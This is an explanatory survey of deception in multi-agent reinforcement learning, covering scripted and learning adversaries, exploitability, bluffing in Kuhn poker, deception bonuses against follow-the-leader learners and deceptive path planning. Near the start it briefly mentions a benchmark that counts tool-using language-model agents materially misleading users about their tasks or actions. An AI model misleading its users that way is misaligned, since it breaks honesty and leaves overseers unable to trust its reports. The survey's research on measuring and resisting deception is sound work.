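# Scripted and Learning Adversaries in Multi-Agent Deception Experiments

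## What scripted and learning adversaries are, and what a deception experiment measures

In a multi-agent deception experiment, a deceiver (one simulated agent or a team) tries to give another agent, the adversary, a false or uncertain belief about a goal, a role or the state of a system. In studies of network defence, the adversary is the attacker. A scripted adversary follows a hand-written rule, while a learning adversary improves its behaviour with experience, and success against one does not mean the same as success against the other.

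In *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, for instance, Ghiya and Sycara (2020) trained a team to hide which of several landmarks was the valuable one from an adversary that headed for whichever landmark had a team member closest to it. The team learned to fool this adversary, which shows at least that some way of moving misleads its rule and that the training method can find it. A test against the original rule cannot show whether the same movements would mislead an adversary that had watched a few rounds and changed its rule.

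In this literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, or to a set of probabilities for possible actions. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number the designers use to express how well things are going. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy through trial and error to collect more reward (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017, *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*). To train such an agent to deceive, designers make its reward depend on the adversary's failure. For example, Ghiya and Sycara rewarded their team more the farther the adversary stayed from the target.

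### Deception as an effect on belief or action

Experimenters mostly define deception without requiring intent, although in ordinary speech a deceiver means to deceive. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, note that psychologists speak of fostering false belief in other minds, and that computer scientists had to broaden the idea to cover machines that have no beliefs in the usual sense. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its effects. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that use software tools, also judges behaviour alone. It counts statements that materially mislead a user about the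 task or the agent's actions, and excludes honest uncertainty and errors caused by a corrupted tool result the model had no reason to suspect.

A deceiver can hide the truth or show something false. Liu and colleagues take this division from the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who called hiding dissimulation and showing simulation. For example, a driver in Paris with three possible destinations can hide the real one by taking a route that makes some progress towards all three, or show a false one by heading straight for it. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes both kinds of deception in computer security. A defender may give a password file a dull name so that intruders overlook it, or may set up a honeypot, a decoy machine that looks worth attacking.

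The distinction affects what a measurement can pick up. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) scores hiding by the entropy of an observer's beliefs, where P(g) is the probability the observer gives to candidate goal g:

entropy = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

If an observer thinks three destinations are equally likely, the entropy of its beliefs is about 1.58 bits. If it gives 90% to one destination and 5% to each of the others, the entropy is about 0.57 bits, whether the favoured destination is the real one or a decoy. Entropy can therefore show that an agent has hidden its destination, but not that it has convinced the observer of a false one. Liu and colleagues describe an older test that detects both kinds of deception. It counts an action as deceptive if, after seeing it, the observer does not rate the real goal as more likely than every alternative.

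When the secret is a player's role, researchers can track how much each action shifts an observer's belief about it. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) gave deceivers a bonus for actions that should lower other players' belief in their true role. Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and expects green players to harvest wood on 60% of their turns and red and blue players on 10%. If a red player harvests wood, a Bayesian observer's probability for red falls from one third to one eighth. The bonus is the negative logarithm of the ratio of the new belief to the old, so this action gets a positive bonus and an action typical of red gets a penalty. The deceiver has to estimate the observer's belief because it cannot observe it directly.

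Other experiments also measure what the adversary does. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), an adversary watches several agents, infers which one matters most, and attacks. The results include both its estimate of each agent's importance and how often it attacks the agent that actually matters most. A rule like "go to the landmark with the nearest agent" has no probabilities to distort, so an experiment can only score the adversary's actions.

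Even when an experiment measures belief, it measures the belief of a particular model of an observer. Liu and colleagues distinguish a naive observer, who does not suspect deception, from one who does. They note that a policy optimised against an assumed observer is optimal only if the real observer reasons the same way, which they think is unlikely. *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018) makes the deceiver's reward depend on the adversary's belief. It assumes that the adversary updates this belief using only its current belief and the agent's latest action, which turns the search for the best deceptive policy into a standard control problem. The adversary's belief can change at each step, but the rule for updating it is fixed.

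### The kinds of adversary

The adversaries in this literature can be sorted by whose policy can change and when. In the table, an episode is one complete run of the game or task.

| Adversary | What stays fixed | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | The adversary's hand-written policy, in training and in the test | The deceiver's policy, during training |
| Mixture of scripts | Every policy in the set | Which script the deceiver meets in a given episode |
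| Learned, then frozen | An adversary policy that earlier training produced | The deceiver's policy, during training |
| Co-trained | Usually both policies, once training ends | Both policies during training, each adjusting to the other |
| Trained afterwards | The finished deceiver's policy | The adversary's policy, as it learns against that deceiver |
| Adapting during play | The method by which the adversary adapts | The adversary's behaviour in the test itself, in response to what it sees |

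Rock-paper-scissors provides unusually clear examples of scripted adversaries. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 programs that play the game for 1,000 rounds at a time, most of them hand-written for competitions in the early 2000s. One always plays rock. Another plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous move, so a script can react to its opponent even though its rule never changes. (Many papers say "heuristic" for "scripted".) When the experimenters draw one of the 43 at random for each episode, a learner faces a mixture of scripts and has to find a strategy that does well against the whole set or identify its current opponent.

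Once a learned adversary stops learning, it is the same kind of fixed target for a deceiver as a script. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses one in a six-card version of poker. An algorithm refined the adversary's strategy over a million iterations and produced a lookup table that no longer changes. Calling such an opponent "learning" without saying when and against whom it learned can mislead readers.

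In co-training, the adversary and its target learn together, so neither faces a fixed opponent. The hidden-role game of Aitchison and colleagues trains the player with the deception bonus in the same run as the players it misleads, and each side's skill therefore depends on the opponents it trained with. An adversary trained afterwards has a different advantage, because its target is no longer learning. *UACER* (2025), a study of robust control rather than deception, fixes the policy at the end of training, trains a dedicated adversary against it, and uses that adversary for the test.

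Adapting during play is different from having learned, though the two are easy to confuse. IocaineBot, the program that won the first rock-paper-scissors competition, is hand-written, yet it keeps several predictions of its opponent's next move, builds counter-strategies from them, and plays whichever has done best so far. StratFormer's neural network keeps its weights fixed at test time and still changes its play as statistics about the opponent accumulate. IocaineBot also has a fixed policy if "policy" means a map from the whole history of play to the next move, so in principle there is a best strategy against it. But for a deceiver, an opponent that adapts is very different in practice from one that doesn't, because a trick that works in round 10 may have stopped working by round 500.

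Any of these adversaries can also be a held-out opponent, meaning one that the deceiver never met in training.

### Why researchers use scripts

The technical reason for using a script is that it gives the learner a fixed problem. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that if the other agents do not learn, the learner can treat them as part of the environment, and methods designed for a single agent are enough. Once the others learn too, their behaviour changes, so the best policy at one moment may be a poor one later. Guarantees that a method such as Q-learning will settle on the best policy assume that the environment's rules do not change. A script also makes failures easier to diagnose, because if the deceiver stops improving, the cause cannot be that the adversary got better.

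Scripts also take little work to create. A nearest-agent rule takes a few lines of code, whereas Lanctot and colleagues ran some of their learners against copies of themselves for 12 days. Other laboratories can use exactly the same opponents, since the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs are in a public software library.

A learned adversary's strength depends on how it was trained. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), a study of attacks on trained agents, compares 432 attackers that differ only in their training settings, each run against six defences. The strongest 5% against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. So a researcher who trains one adversary with one set of settings can't assume it is the worst case.

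Some real opponents are scripts too. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a password file has a dull name so that automated searches for files named "pass" will miss it. A deceiver that defeats such a search has succeeded, at least until the intruder edits the search.

### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has a way to state what a fixed opponent leaves out. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write u(π, σ) for the deceiver's average payoff when it plays policy π and the adversary plays policy σ. The value of the game, V, is the highest average payoff that the deceiver can guarantee itself whatever the adversary does. The adversary's best response to π is the σ that makes u(π, σ) as small as possible. Exploitability is then the gap between the value and this worst case, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*,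 set it out for a single player's policy:

exploitability(π) = V − min over σ of u(π, σ)

A policy's exploitability is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy guarantees the value of the game. Caen and colleagues define it from the opponent's side, as the extra payoff an opponent can obtain by countering the policy perfectly. In a zero-sum game, the two definitions give the same number.

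In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is 0. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Policy | Against always rock | Against always paper | Against always scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Half paper, a quarter each rock and scissors | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
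| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the only adversary in the experiment is a script that always plays rock. Always playing paper wins every round, so a learner with no other experience has every reason to settle on it. But an opponent that always plays scissors would beat it by a point every round, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. Uniform random play averages zero against the script and any other opponent. The strategy in the middle row, which leans towards paper, wins an average of a quarter of a point per round against the script but loses the same amount to an opponent that notices the lean and plays scissors.

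The measurements by Lanctot and colleagues agree. Over 1,000 rounds, "always paper" lost an average of 613.5 points against the 43 programs, and 999.2 against the program that did best against it. Uniform play averaged 0.00. Its measured exploitability was 9.31 instead of zero, which they attribute to taking a maximum over noisy estimates and to how the programs generate random numbers.

A score against one opponent is an average over a sample of one, not a bound on how badly the policy can do. Testing against more opponents improves the average but still doesn't give a bound. When Lanctot and colleagues trained a learner against the whole set of programs, it reached about 220 points per episode. When they trained it on 33 and tested it on the other 10, it averaged 120 to 130, so some of its skill carried over to new opponents but much of it did not. Average scores also may not show which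 of two policies would win a direct match. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), where language models wrote and revised game strategies, one method scored lower than another against the fixed panel of opponents but won their direct matches.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) examines programs from that year's computer poker competition and finds that all of them, including the second- and third-best performers, are substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), a study of a program for the board game Diplomacy, also measures exploitability, because good results against people do not show how those people might adapt once they know the program.

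Exploitability doesn't fully measure how good a policy is, though. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, although the first is clearly better. The formula also requires two sides with strictly opposed payoffs, which some deception games lack. The hidden-role game of Aitchison and colleagues, for example, has three teams and is not zero-sum, so it has no single value from which to subtract. In large games, nobody can compute the best response exactly, so researchers estimate it, often by training an adversary against the frozen policy. Apart from sampling error, this method can only underestimate exploitability, because a better adversary may exist.

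## Theory: when deception can succeed against an opponent who learns

A policy with zero exploitability can still deceive. Bluffing in poker is the standard example, and the arithmetic is simplest in a game that Harold Kuhn published in 1950, which uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take a card, leaving the third unseen. The first player can bet one more chip or check, which means betting nothing. If she bets, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. If she checks, the second player can then bet or check.

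### How often to bluff

Suppose the second player holds the Queen and the first player bets. The bettor has either the King, which wins if the second player calls, or the Jack, which loses. A bet with the Jack is a bluff. The pot now contains three chips, so a call risks one chip to win three. If b is the share of bets that are bluffs, the average gain from calling instead of folding, in chips, is

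3b − (1 − b) = 4b − 1

The gain is zero when b is a quarter. The second player then does equally well by calling or folding, so experience will not help her choose. The bettor, who gets the King and the Jack equally often, can reach this rate by betting with every King and one Jack in three.

If she always bets, whichever of the two cards she holds, half her bets are bluffs, and the second player gains one chip on average from each call. The table shows her average result per hand when the second player holds the Queen, counting the chip she put in at the start.

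| Bettor's policy | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bets every King, never the Jack | 0 | +0.50 |
| Bets every King and one Jack in three | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Bets every King and every Jack | +1 | 0 |

A deceiver trained only against a script that always folds would learn to bluff with every Jack, because that earns the most. Once the opponent learned to call, always bluffing would do worse than either of the other policies.

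The same thing happens over the whole game. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If she bluffs with every Jack and otherwise keeps to an equilibrium policy, an opponent who plays the other two cards well loses 1/18 per hand by always folding the Queen and wins 5/18 by always calling with it. Constant bluffing therefore has an exploitability of 4/18, or about 0.22 chips per hand.

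### Lies that only some opponents believe

A failed bluff loses the bluffer a chip, but some deceptive signals carry no penalty. A rational opponent should ignore these, at least where the two sides' interests are completely opposed. If some message reliably led the listener to do what suited the sender, the sender would send it whatever his real plan was, so the listener would have no reason to believe it.

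*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais before attacking Normandy in 1944. Its model allows for boundedly rational players, who, roughly, think through their opponents' reasoning only up to a point, and for rational players who take this into account. In some of its main cases, the rational players exploit the boundedly rational ones without being fooled themselves.

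Deception may achieve a high average success rate by fooling only part of the population. Suppose six defenders in ten believe a feint, and the other four ignore it and guess between two beaches. The attacker finds the real landing place undefended 80% of the time, up from 50% with no feint, and the whole increase comes from the six who believe it. A scripted adversary that takes movement at face value behaves like those six.

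Feints by a moving agent fall between bluffs and free messages, because a detour uses time or fuel. According to *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025), earlier work typically optimised the route for a deceiver who already knew how the observer drew its inferences. The paper drops that assumption and treats the problem as a zero-sum Bayesian game, in which both sides maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs. How far the deceiver should detour then depends on what the observer will do with its belief, which a score for the belief alone leaves out.

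### The deception bonus

Deception beyond a well-judged bluff can work not only on opponents who reason poorly or don't learn, but also on those who learn from the past, because their learning gives a deceiver something to manipulate. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) compare such a deceiver to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money.

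Some learners choose their next move based only on how often the deceiver has played each action. The main example here is follow-the-leader, also called empirical risk minimisation, which always chooses the action that would have earned the most against the deceiver's past moves. This is the best strategy if the deceiver draws each move at random from a fixed distribution. A deceiver can profit by planning its moves in advance while the learner treats them as random draws.

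The benchmark for honest play is the best fixed mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for the possible moves, that the deceiver could announce in advance to an opponent who then gives its best response. The deception bonus over T rounds is

bonus = (highest total payoff from any sequence of T moves against the learner) − T × (average payoff per round of the best announced strategy)

Bluffing with a Jack one time in three is not deception in this sense, because the bettor could announce the rate and lose nothing. Ahmadi and colleagues regard this kind of randomness as mere unpredictability. Researchers who count as deceptive any policy that leaves the adversary uncertain would disagree, so whether deception can succeed against an opponent who plays a best response depends partly on the definition.

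One of their games shows how the bonus arises. Each cell gives the deceiver's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays a | Learner plays b | Learner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays a | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0, tiny reward |
| Deceiver plays b | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 0, tiny reward |

The learner tries to match the deceiver's move, but can opt out by playing c. The deceiver can't earn more than zero with any strategy it announces. If the deceiver plays a and b equally often, the learner opts out, and if the deceiver clearly favors one move, the learner matches it.

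Now suppose the deceiver alternates between b and a, starting with b. In round 1 the learner has no history, so all its actions tie and it plays a by default. The deceiver's b wins a point. In round 2 the learner has seen only b, so it plays b, and the deceiver's a wins again. The learner has now seen each move once, so a and b both score zero and the tiny reward makes c look best. After the deceiver plays b in round 3, b scores highest again, so the learner plays b in round 4, just as the deceiver switches to a.

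| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | b | a | b | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Learner | a | b | c | b | c | b | c | b | c | b |
| Deceiver's payoff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The deceiver earns 6 points in ten rounds, and about half a point per round for as long as the game lasts. The learner's counts are accurate throughout, but the deceiver can exploit the learner because it ignores the order of the moves. An opponent that noticed the alternation could match every move.

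The size of the bonus depends heavily on the game. Ahmadi and colleagues add a move to the game above that wins the deceiver an arbitrarily large prize if the learner plays c. The deceiver only needs to open with b and a to set this up. The best announced strategy earns almost nothing in this game, because an opponent who knows the probabilities will play c only if the big loss is very unlikely.

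Some games have no bonus at all, because deception can help only if the opponent's choice depends on what it expects the deceiver to do. In one such game, the deceiver would earn 10 points if it played *a* and its opponent played *b*, but the opponent always earns more from *a* than from *b*, whatever the deceiver does. The opponent therefore never plays *b*, regardless of earlier moves.

To find the typical bonus, Ahmadi and colleagues generated random games with payoffs between −1 and 1 and ran 500 trials per setting against a follow-the-leader opponent. The average bonus was low when the two sides' payoffs were independent and much larger in zero-sum games. In zero-sum games it rose with the number of actions, perhaps because a larger game is more likely to contain a profitable reply to whatever the learner does next. It also grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner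 did not become harder to fool with experience.

### How hard it is to find the best deception

A deceiver who knows the learner's rule still has to work out the best sequence of moves, because taking the highest immediate payoff each round can earn less overall. In another game from the same paper, that strategy earns 1 point per round. Giving up the payoff in every second round lures the learner into a reply that gives the deceiver a much higher payoff in the following round.

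Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method that keeps a table with an entry for every possible combination of action counts. Over 100 rounds, it needs on the order of 27 million steps when each side has three actions, which is easy for a computer, but about 10²³ when each side has ten. They also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games and even if the deceiver seeks only any fixed fraction of the best payoff. NP-hard means that no known method stays fast on every instance as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

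This protects a learner only weakly, because it concerns the worst cases, and the alternating trick above takes almost no computation. The deceiver may not need to know exactly which rule the learner uses. If the learner uses one of a known family of rules and remembers only a limited number of recent moves, another of their algorithms earns at least half of the best possible payoff, minus a loss that becomes negligible over a long game. The algorithm relies on a "blank" move that gives both sides a payoff of zero and lets the deceiver clear the learner's memory.

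### Learning rules that permit no bonus

Some learning rules are better than follow-the-leader. A learner's regret is the total it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, minus what it actually earned. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero (or below) however its opponent plays. Follow-the-leader is not a no-regret learner. In the ten rounds above it lost 6 points, while playing c throughout would have lost none.

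In a zero-sum game, deception gains nothing in the long run against a learner with no regret. Some single action would have earned the learner at least the value of the game against whatever mixture of moves the deceiver played. A no-regret learner averages at least that much in the long run, so the deceiver gets no more than it could have guaranteed honestly. The steady bonuses in random zero-sum games therefore arise because the learner uses follow-the-leader, and they would fade against a no-regret learner.

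When the payoffs are not strictly opposed, the no-regret property is too weak to rule out gains from deception. Ahmadi and colleagues credit Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) with showing that, against a "mean-based" no-regret learner, a deceiver can in some games earn more than its best announced strategy would. A mean-based learner rarely plays actions whose past results are clearly worse. In 2022, Mansour and co-authors characterised the learning rules that never allow the deceiver this extra gain.

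A stricter condition, no swap regret, is enough to rule out a lasting bonus. Swap regret measures how much better the learner would have done by replacing one of its actions with another everywhere it used it. In the alternating game, the learner played b five times, and the deceiver played a each of those times. Playing a instead would have turned those five losses into wins.

The condition works because, if no swap would have helped the learner, each action it played was a best response to the deceiver's average behaviour in the rounds where it played that action. If the deceiver had announced that average as a mixed strategy, the learner would have replied with the same action. So, leaving ties aside, the deceiver's average payoff in those rounds can't exceed its payoff from the best strategy it could have announced.

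These guarantees are about long-run averages. A no-regret learner can still lose a lot in early rounds, and later rounds may not matter to a deceiver that needs to succeed only once, as the Allies did.

### Observers that retrain and learners that explore

A neural-network observer rarely comes with such a guarantee. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies one that is first trained on non-deceptive routes. On each trip, it sees the first part of the route and predicts the destination. After the trip, it receives the full route and the true destination and updates its network. The deceiver sees the probability the observer gave to each destination.

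Cao and colleagues report that existing methods of deceptive path planning, which assume a fixed observer, deteriorate badly under these conditions. Updating the deceiver after each trip helps somewhat, but the observer has already improved by then, and the deceiver falls further behind. Their method also adjusts the deceiver's starting policy every few trips, using the accumulated feedback to anticipate how the observer will change. In grid-world tests, it sustained the deception at a competitive path cost. This fits the theory of the deception bonus, because the deceiver gains from predicting the observer's updates. However, the method relies on seeing the observer's probabilities after every trip, which a real deceiver could seldom do.

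Learners can also be vulnerable because they have to experiment. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) considers two players who each choose a quantity and want to keep their own costs low. Neither knows the formula for its costs, so each adds a small random change to its choice, observes the cost, and moves its choice in the direction that seems to lower it. This method works because the players' random changes are independent, so the effects of the other player's experiments average out.

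Now suppose one player gets a leaked signal, possibly a noisy one, about the other's random change before acting, and shifts its own action to match. The victim will attribute to its own experiment a change in cost that the deceiver partly caused. Apart from a small error due to the size of the experiments, the victim's average estimate, when each player controls a single quantity, becomes

estimated slope = true slope + c × Γ × (effect of the deceiver's action on the victim's cost)

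Here c is how strongly the deceiver reacts to the signal, and Γ measures how closely the signal tracks the victim's experiment. Suppose a one-unit increase in the victim's quantity would lower its cost by 2, and a one-unit increase in the deceiver's quantity raises the victim's cost by 3. With c and Γ both equal to 1, the victim estimates that adding a unit changes its cost by −2 + 3 = +1, so it lowers its quantity, which is the wrong direction. If the deceiver intercepts the signal only half the time, the estimate is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the victim moves in the right direction but underestimates the benefit.

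The deceiver never alters the victim's cost readings. Tang and colleagues prove that both players settle close to a shifted equilibrium if the game has a single equilibrium and satisfies a standard stability condition, and the deceiver doesn't react too strongly. More experience doesn't correct the bias, because every new observation contains it. The shift does not always benefit the deceiver, and Tang and colleagues give separate conditions for when it does. The bias disappears if the signal is uncorrelated with the victim's experiments, so the victim may be able to protect itself by acting at a different time from the deceiver or by masking its experiments with extra random noise.

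### The limit on any observer

When the deceiver's policy is fixed, there is a ceiling on how well any observer can do, whatever its method of learning. Suppose the observer knows the policy and how likely each goal is beforehand. Its best guess after an observation o is the goal g with the highest probability given o. Averaging that highest probability over all the observations it might receive gives what can be called the Bayes hit rate:

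Bayes hit rate = Σ over o of P(o) × (max over g of P(g | o))

Computer security researchers use the same quantity for an attacker who gets one guess at a secret. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) defines it as "a posteriori vulnerability". In *Bayes Security* (2020), it equals one minus the Bayes risk, which is the lowest error rate any guesser can achieve.

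The Bayes hit rate can be very different from a script's score. Suppose a deceiver has two equally likely destinations and always sets off towards the wrong one. A scripted observer that guesses whichever destination the deceiver is approaching is wrong every time, so the deception appears perfect. But the Bayes hit rate is 100%, because an observer that has learned this pattern can infer the real destination from the first move. If the deceiver chose its first move by tossing a coin, the script would be right half the time, and at that stage no observer could do better.

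A lower hit rate is not always better for the deceiver, though. In the three-card game, an opponent with the Queen can try to guess the first player's card from whether the first player bets. If the first player never bluffs, the Bayes hit rate is 100%. If she bluffs with one Jack in three, it is 5/6, and if she bets every time, it falls to 1/2, the same as guessing blind. But against an opponent who calls, betting every time earns less than bluffing with one Jack in three.

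Some planning methods aim to keep the hit rate low even when the observer knows the method. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, assume an observer with incomplete sensors. In their example, a robot stacks blocks, and the sensors detect whether it is holding a block and whether that block came from the table, but not which block it is. The observer knows the robot's possible goals and what each reading could mean, and it lists every state that fits the readings. A plan is k-ambiguous if it achieves the real goal and the final list is consistent with at least k of the possible goals.

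An observer with a copy of the planning program may still find the real goal. Suppose the readings are consistent with three goals. The observer can run the program once for each, and if only one run produces those readings, that run's goal is the real one. *Explicability?* (2018) notes this weakness and defines a planning algorithm as secure if it produces the same observations whichever goal it is given.

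One way to remove the weakness is for the robot to pick one of the k goals at random and give the program that goal instead of its real one. If the resulting readings are consistent with all k goals, some plan for the real goal also produces them, and the robot can follow that plan. An opponent who reruns the program can then learn only the randomly chosen goal.

If the robot draws from the same k goals whichever one is real, the sensor readings give the observer no evidence about the real goal. With k equally likely goals, the Bayes hit rate is 1/k, however many runs the observer has watched. This protection depends on gaps in the sensors and would disappear if the observer could see exactly which blocks the robot had stacked. Finding a suitable plan can also require a lot of computation. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a k-ambiguous plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete,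 so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

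## Experiments in which the adversary follows a script

Ghiya and Sycara presented their experiment with landmarks at a robotics workshop in 2020 and call the results preliminary. The experiment is still useful because the adversary's rule can be stated in one sentence, so readers can work out what a team gains by fooling the adversary and what a different adversary could do if the team behaved the same way.

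### The landmark task

The team has two or three agents, and the simulated world has as many landmarks as the team has members. One landmark is the target, and only the team knows which. The adversary sees all the landmarks and has to work out the target from how the team moves. It heads for whichever landmark has a team member closest to it, using only current positions, so it never learns from earlier steps or episodes.

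Every team member runs a copy of the same neural network, which takes in the agent's own position and velocity, the positions of the landmarks and the position of the adversary. The agents exchange messages, and each then chooses its own acceleration. The team gets one shared reward with two parts:

reward = (coverage weight × coverage) + (deception weight × deception)

Coverage is higher when the agents are closer to the landmarks, with one agent at each. Deception is higher when the adversary is farther from the target. The two parts can conflict, because an agent standing on the target improves coverage but may also draw the adversary there.

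When Ghiya and Sycara first tried the deception reward, the team learned nothing sensible. They then split the training into two stages, an easy-to-hard schedule known as curriculum learning. In the first stage, the team earned reward only for coverage, until it covered all the landmarks with a high success rate. In the second, they gradually added the deception reward, with a weight of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. A weight of 0.5 made training fail again.

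The table gives averages over 30 episodes. A step counts as good coverage if the distance between the agents and the landmarks, matched one to one, is at most 0.1.

| Team size | Deception weight | "Target select" | Steps of good coverage | Adversary's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 19.8 ± 7.0 | 38.5 ± 5.3 | 0.77 ± 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 18.0 ± 7.4 | 36.0 ± 6.0 | 0.76 ± 0.32 |
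| 2 | 0.3 | 14.5 ± 5.5 | 29.2 ± 8.6 | 0.82 ± 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 11.6 ± 8.3 | 14.4 ± 9.5 | 0.85 ± 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 11.3 ± 5.8 | 37.4 ± 8.1 | 0.93 ± 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10.03 ± 6.4 | 30.0 ± 11.2 | 0.97 ± 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9.3 ± 6.3 | 28.8 ± 8.0 | 0.94 ± 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 8.5 ± 7.4 | 9.5 ± 9.2 | 0.94 ± 0.39 |

Ghiya and Sycara never define "target select", but they discuss it as the number of times the adversary selects the target, so it is probably a count of steps per episode. On that reading, raising the deception weight made the adversary choose the target less often, but the team also covered the landmarks much less well. With two agents, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced selections by about 5 and steps of good coverage by about 9. The last increase, to 0.4, reduced selections by only 3 more and steps of good coverage by another 15. Coverage fell because the agent assigned to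 the target learned to stand a short distance from it.

If the reported spreads are standard deviations across the 30 episodes, the two-agent fall from 19.8 to 11.6 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The three-agent fall from 11.3 to 8.5 is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. These estimates don't account for differences between training runs, and the paper mentions no repeated runs.

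The last column is harder to reconcile with the claim of deception. The team received the deception reward for keeping the adversary far from the target, but that distance hardly changed. With three agents, it was 0.93 at the lowest weight and 0.94 at the highest.

There is also no baseline with a deception weight of zero. When a team has learned only coverage and has an agent on every landmark, tiny differences in distance already determine which landmark the adversary picks under the closest-agent rule. The adversary might head for the target only about half the time with two landmarks and a third of the time with three. The results therefore can't show how much of the adversary's confusion came from the deception reward and how much from good coverage.

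Ghiya and Sycara write that they tried a learning adversary as well as the scripted one, but they report results only for the scripted one and name experiments with a learning adversary as future work. Nobody appears to have published that follow-up on their set-up, though others have used similar tasks. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a variant in which neither side knows the target at first and the adversary earns a reward for reaching it. In *Q-MARL* (2025), the team and the adversary trained together, and the team tried to occupy every landmark.

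### One behaviour under two rules

A constructed example shows how much the result could depend on the adversary's rule. There are three landmarks and three agents. Two agents each stand within 0.1 of a different decoy landmark, and the third stands 0.2 from the target. Under the closest-agent rule, the adversary never chooses the target, because a decoy always has an agent closer to it. If the adversary instead heads for the landmark whose nearest agent is farthest away, it chooses the target every time. The same team behaviour therefore counts as perfect deception under the first rule and full disclosure under the second. The Bayes hit rate, the best that any observer could do, is 100% in both cases.

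The team could protect itself by sometimes covering a decoy loosely instead of the target. Let p be the probability that the loosely covered landmark is the target, and suppose the team treats the two decoys alike. If the two closely covered landmarks are equally likely to have the closest agent, an adversary following the closest-agent rule finds the target with probability (1 − p)/2, and one following the reversed rule finds it with probability p.

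| How often the team stands off the target (p) | Closest-agent rule finds the target | Reversed rule finds the target | Bayes hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| One time in three | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two times in three | 17% | 67% | 67% |
| Always | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The team reveals the least when it stays away from each landmark equally often. But if it trains against an adversary that follows the closest-agent rule, its reward increases with p, so training moves it towards the bottom row, where an adversary with a different rule would do best.

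The team in the actual experiment was less regular than this, since the adversary still selected the target fairly often at every weight. A reversed rule might have done well against the team, though not perfectly. Testing one on the trained team would have taken very little extra work and helped to show whether staying away from the target confused adversaries in general or only the one used in training.

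The success against the script is still meaningful. The agents learned to stand off the target without being programmed to, and the failures with the deception reward at the start and at a weight of 0.5 show that they might not have learned it. Beating the script may also be enough if the real adversary follows the same rule, as would a drone that flew to wherever it detected the tightest guard.

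### Routes that keep an observer guessing

When an agent hides its destination, the script can be a rule for forming beliefs as well as a rule for moving. The ambiguity model, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the best-known example in reinforcement learning. For each possible destination g, it uses an estimate, Q_g(s, a), of how much reward an agent bound for g could expect after taking action a at position s. It then adds up how far the moves so far have fallen short of the best ones available:

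Δ_g = Σ [Q_g(s, a) − max over a′ of Q_g(s, a′)]

The total is zero if every move was ideal for reaching g, and negative otherwise. The modelled observer's belief in g is proportional to

P(g) × exp(Δ_g)

where P(g) is its belief before the journey starts. At each step, the agent rules out moves that make too little progress towards its real destination. From the rest, it picks the one that leaves the observer's beliefs with the highest entropy.

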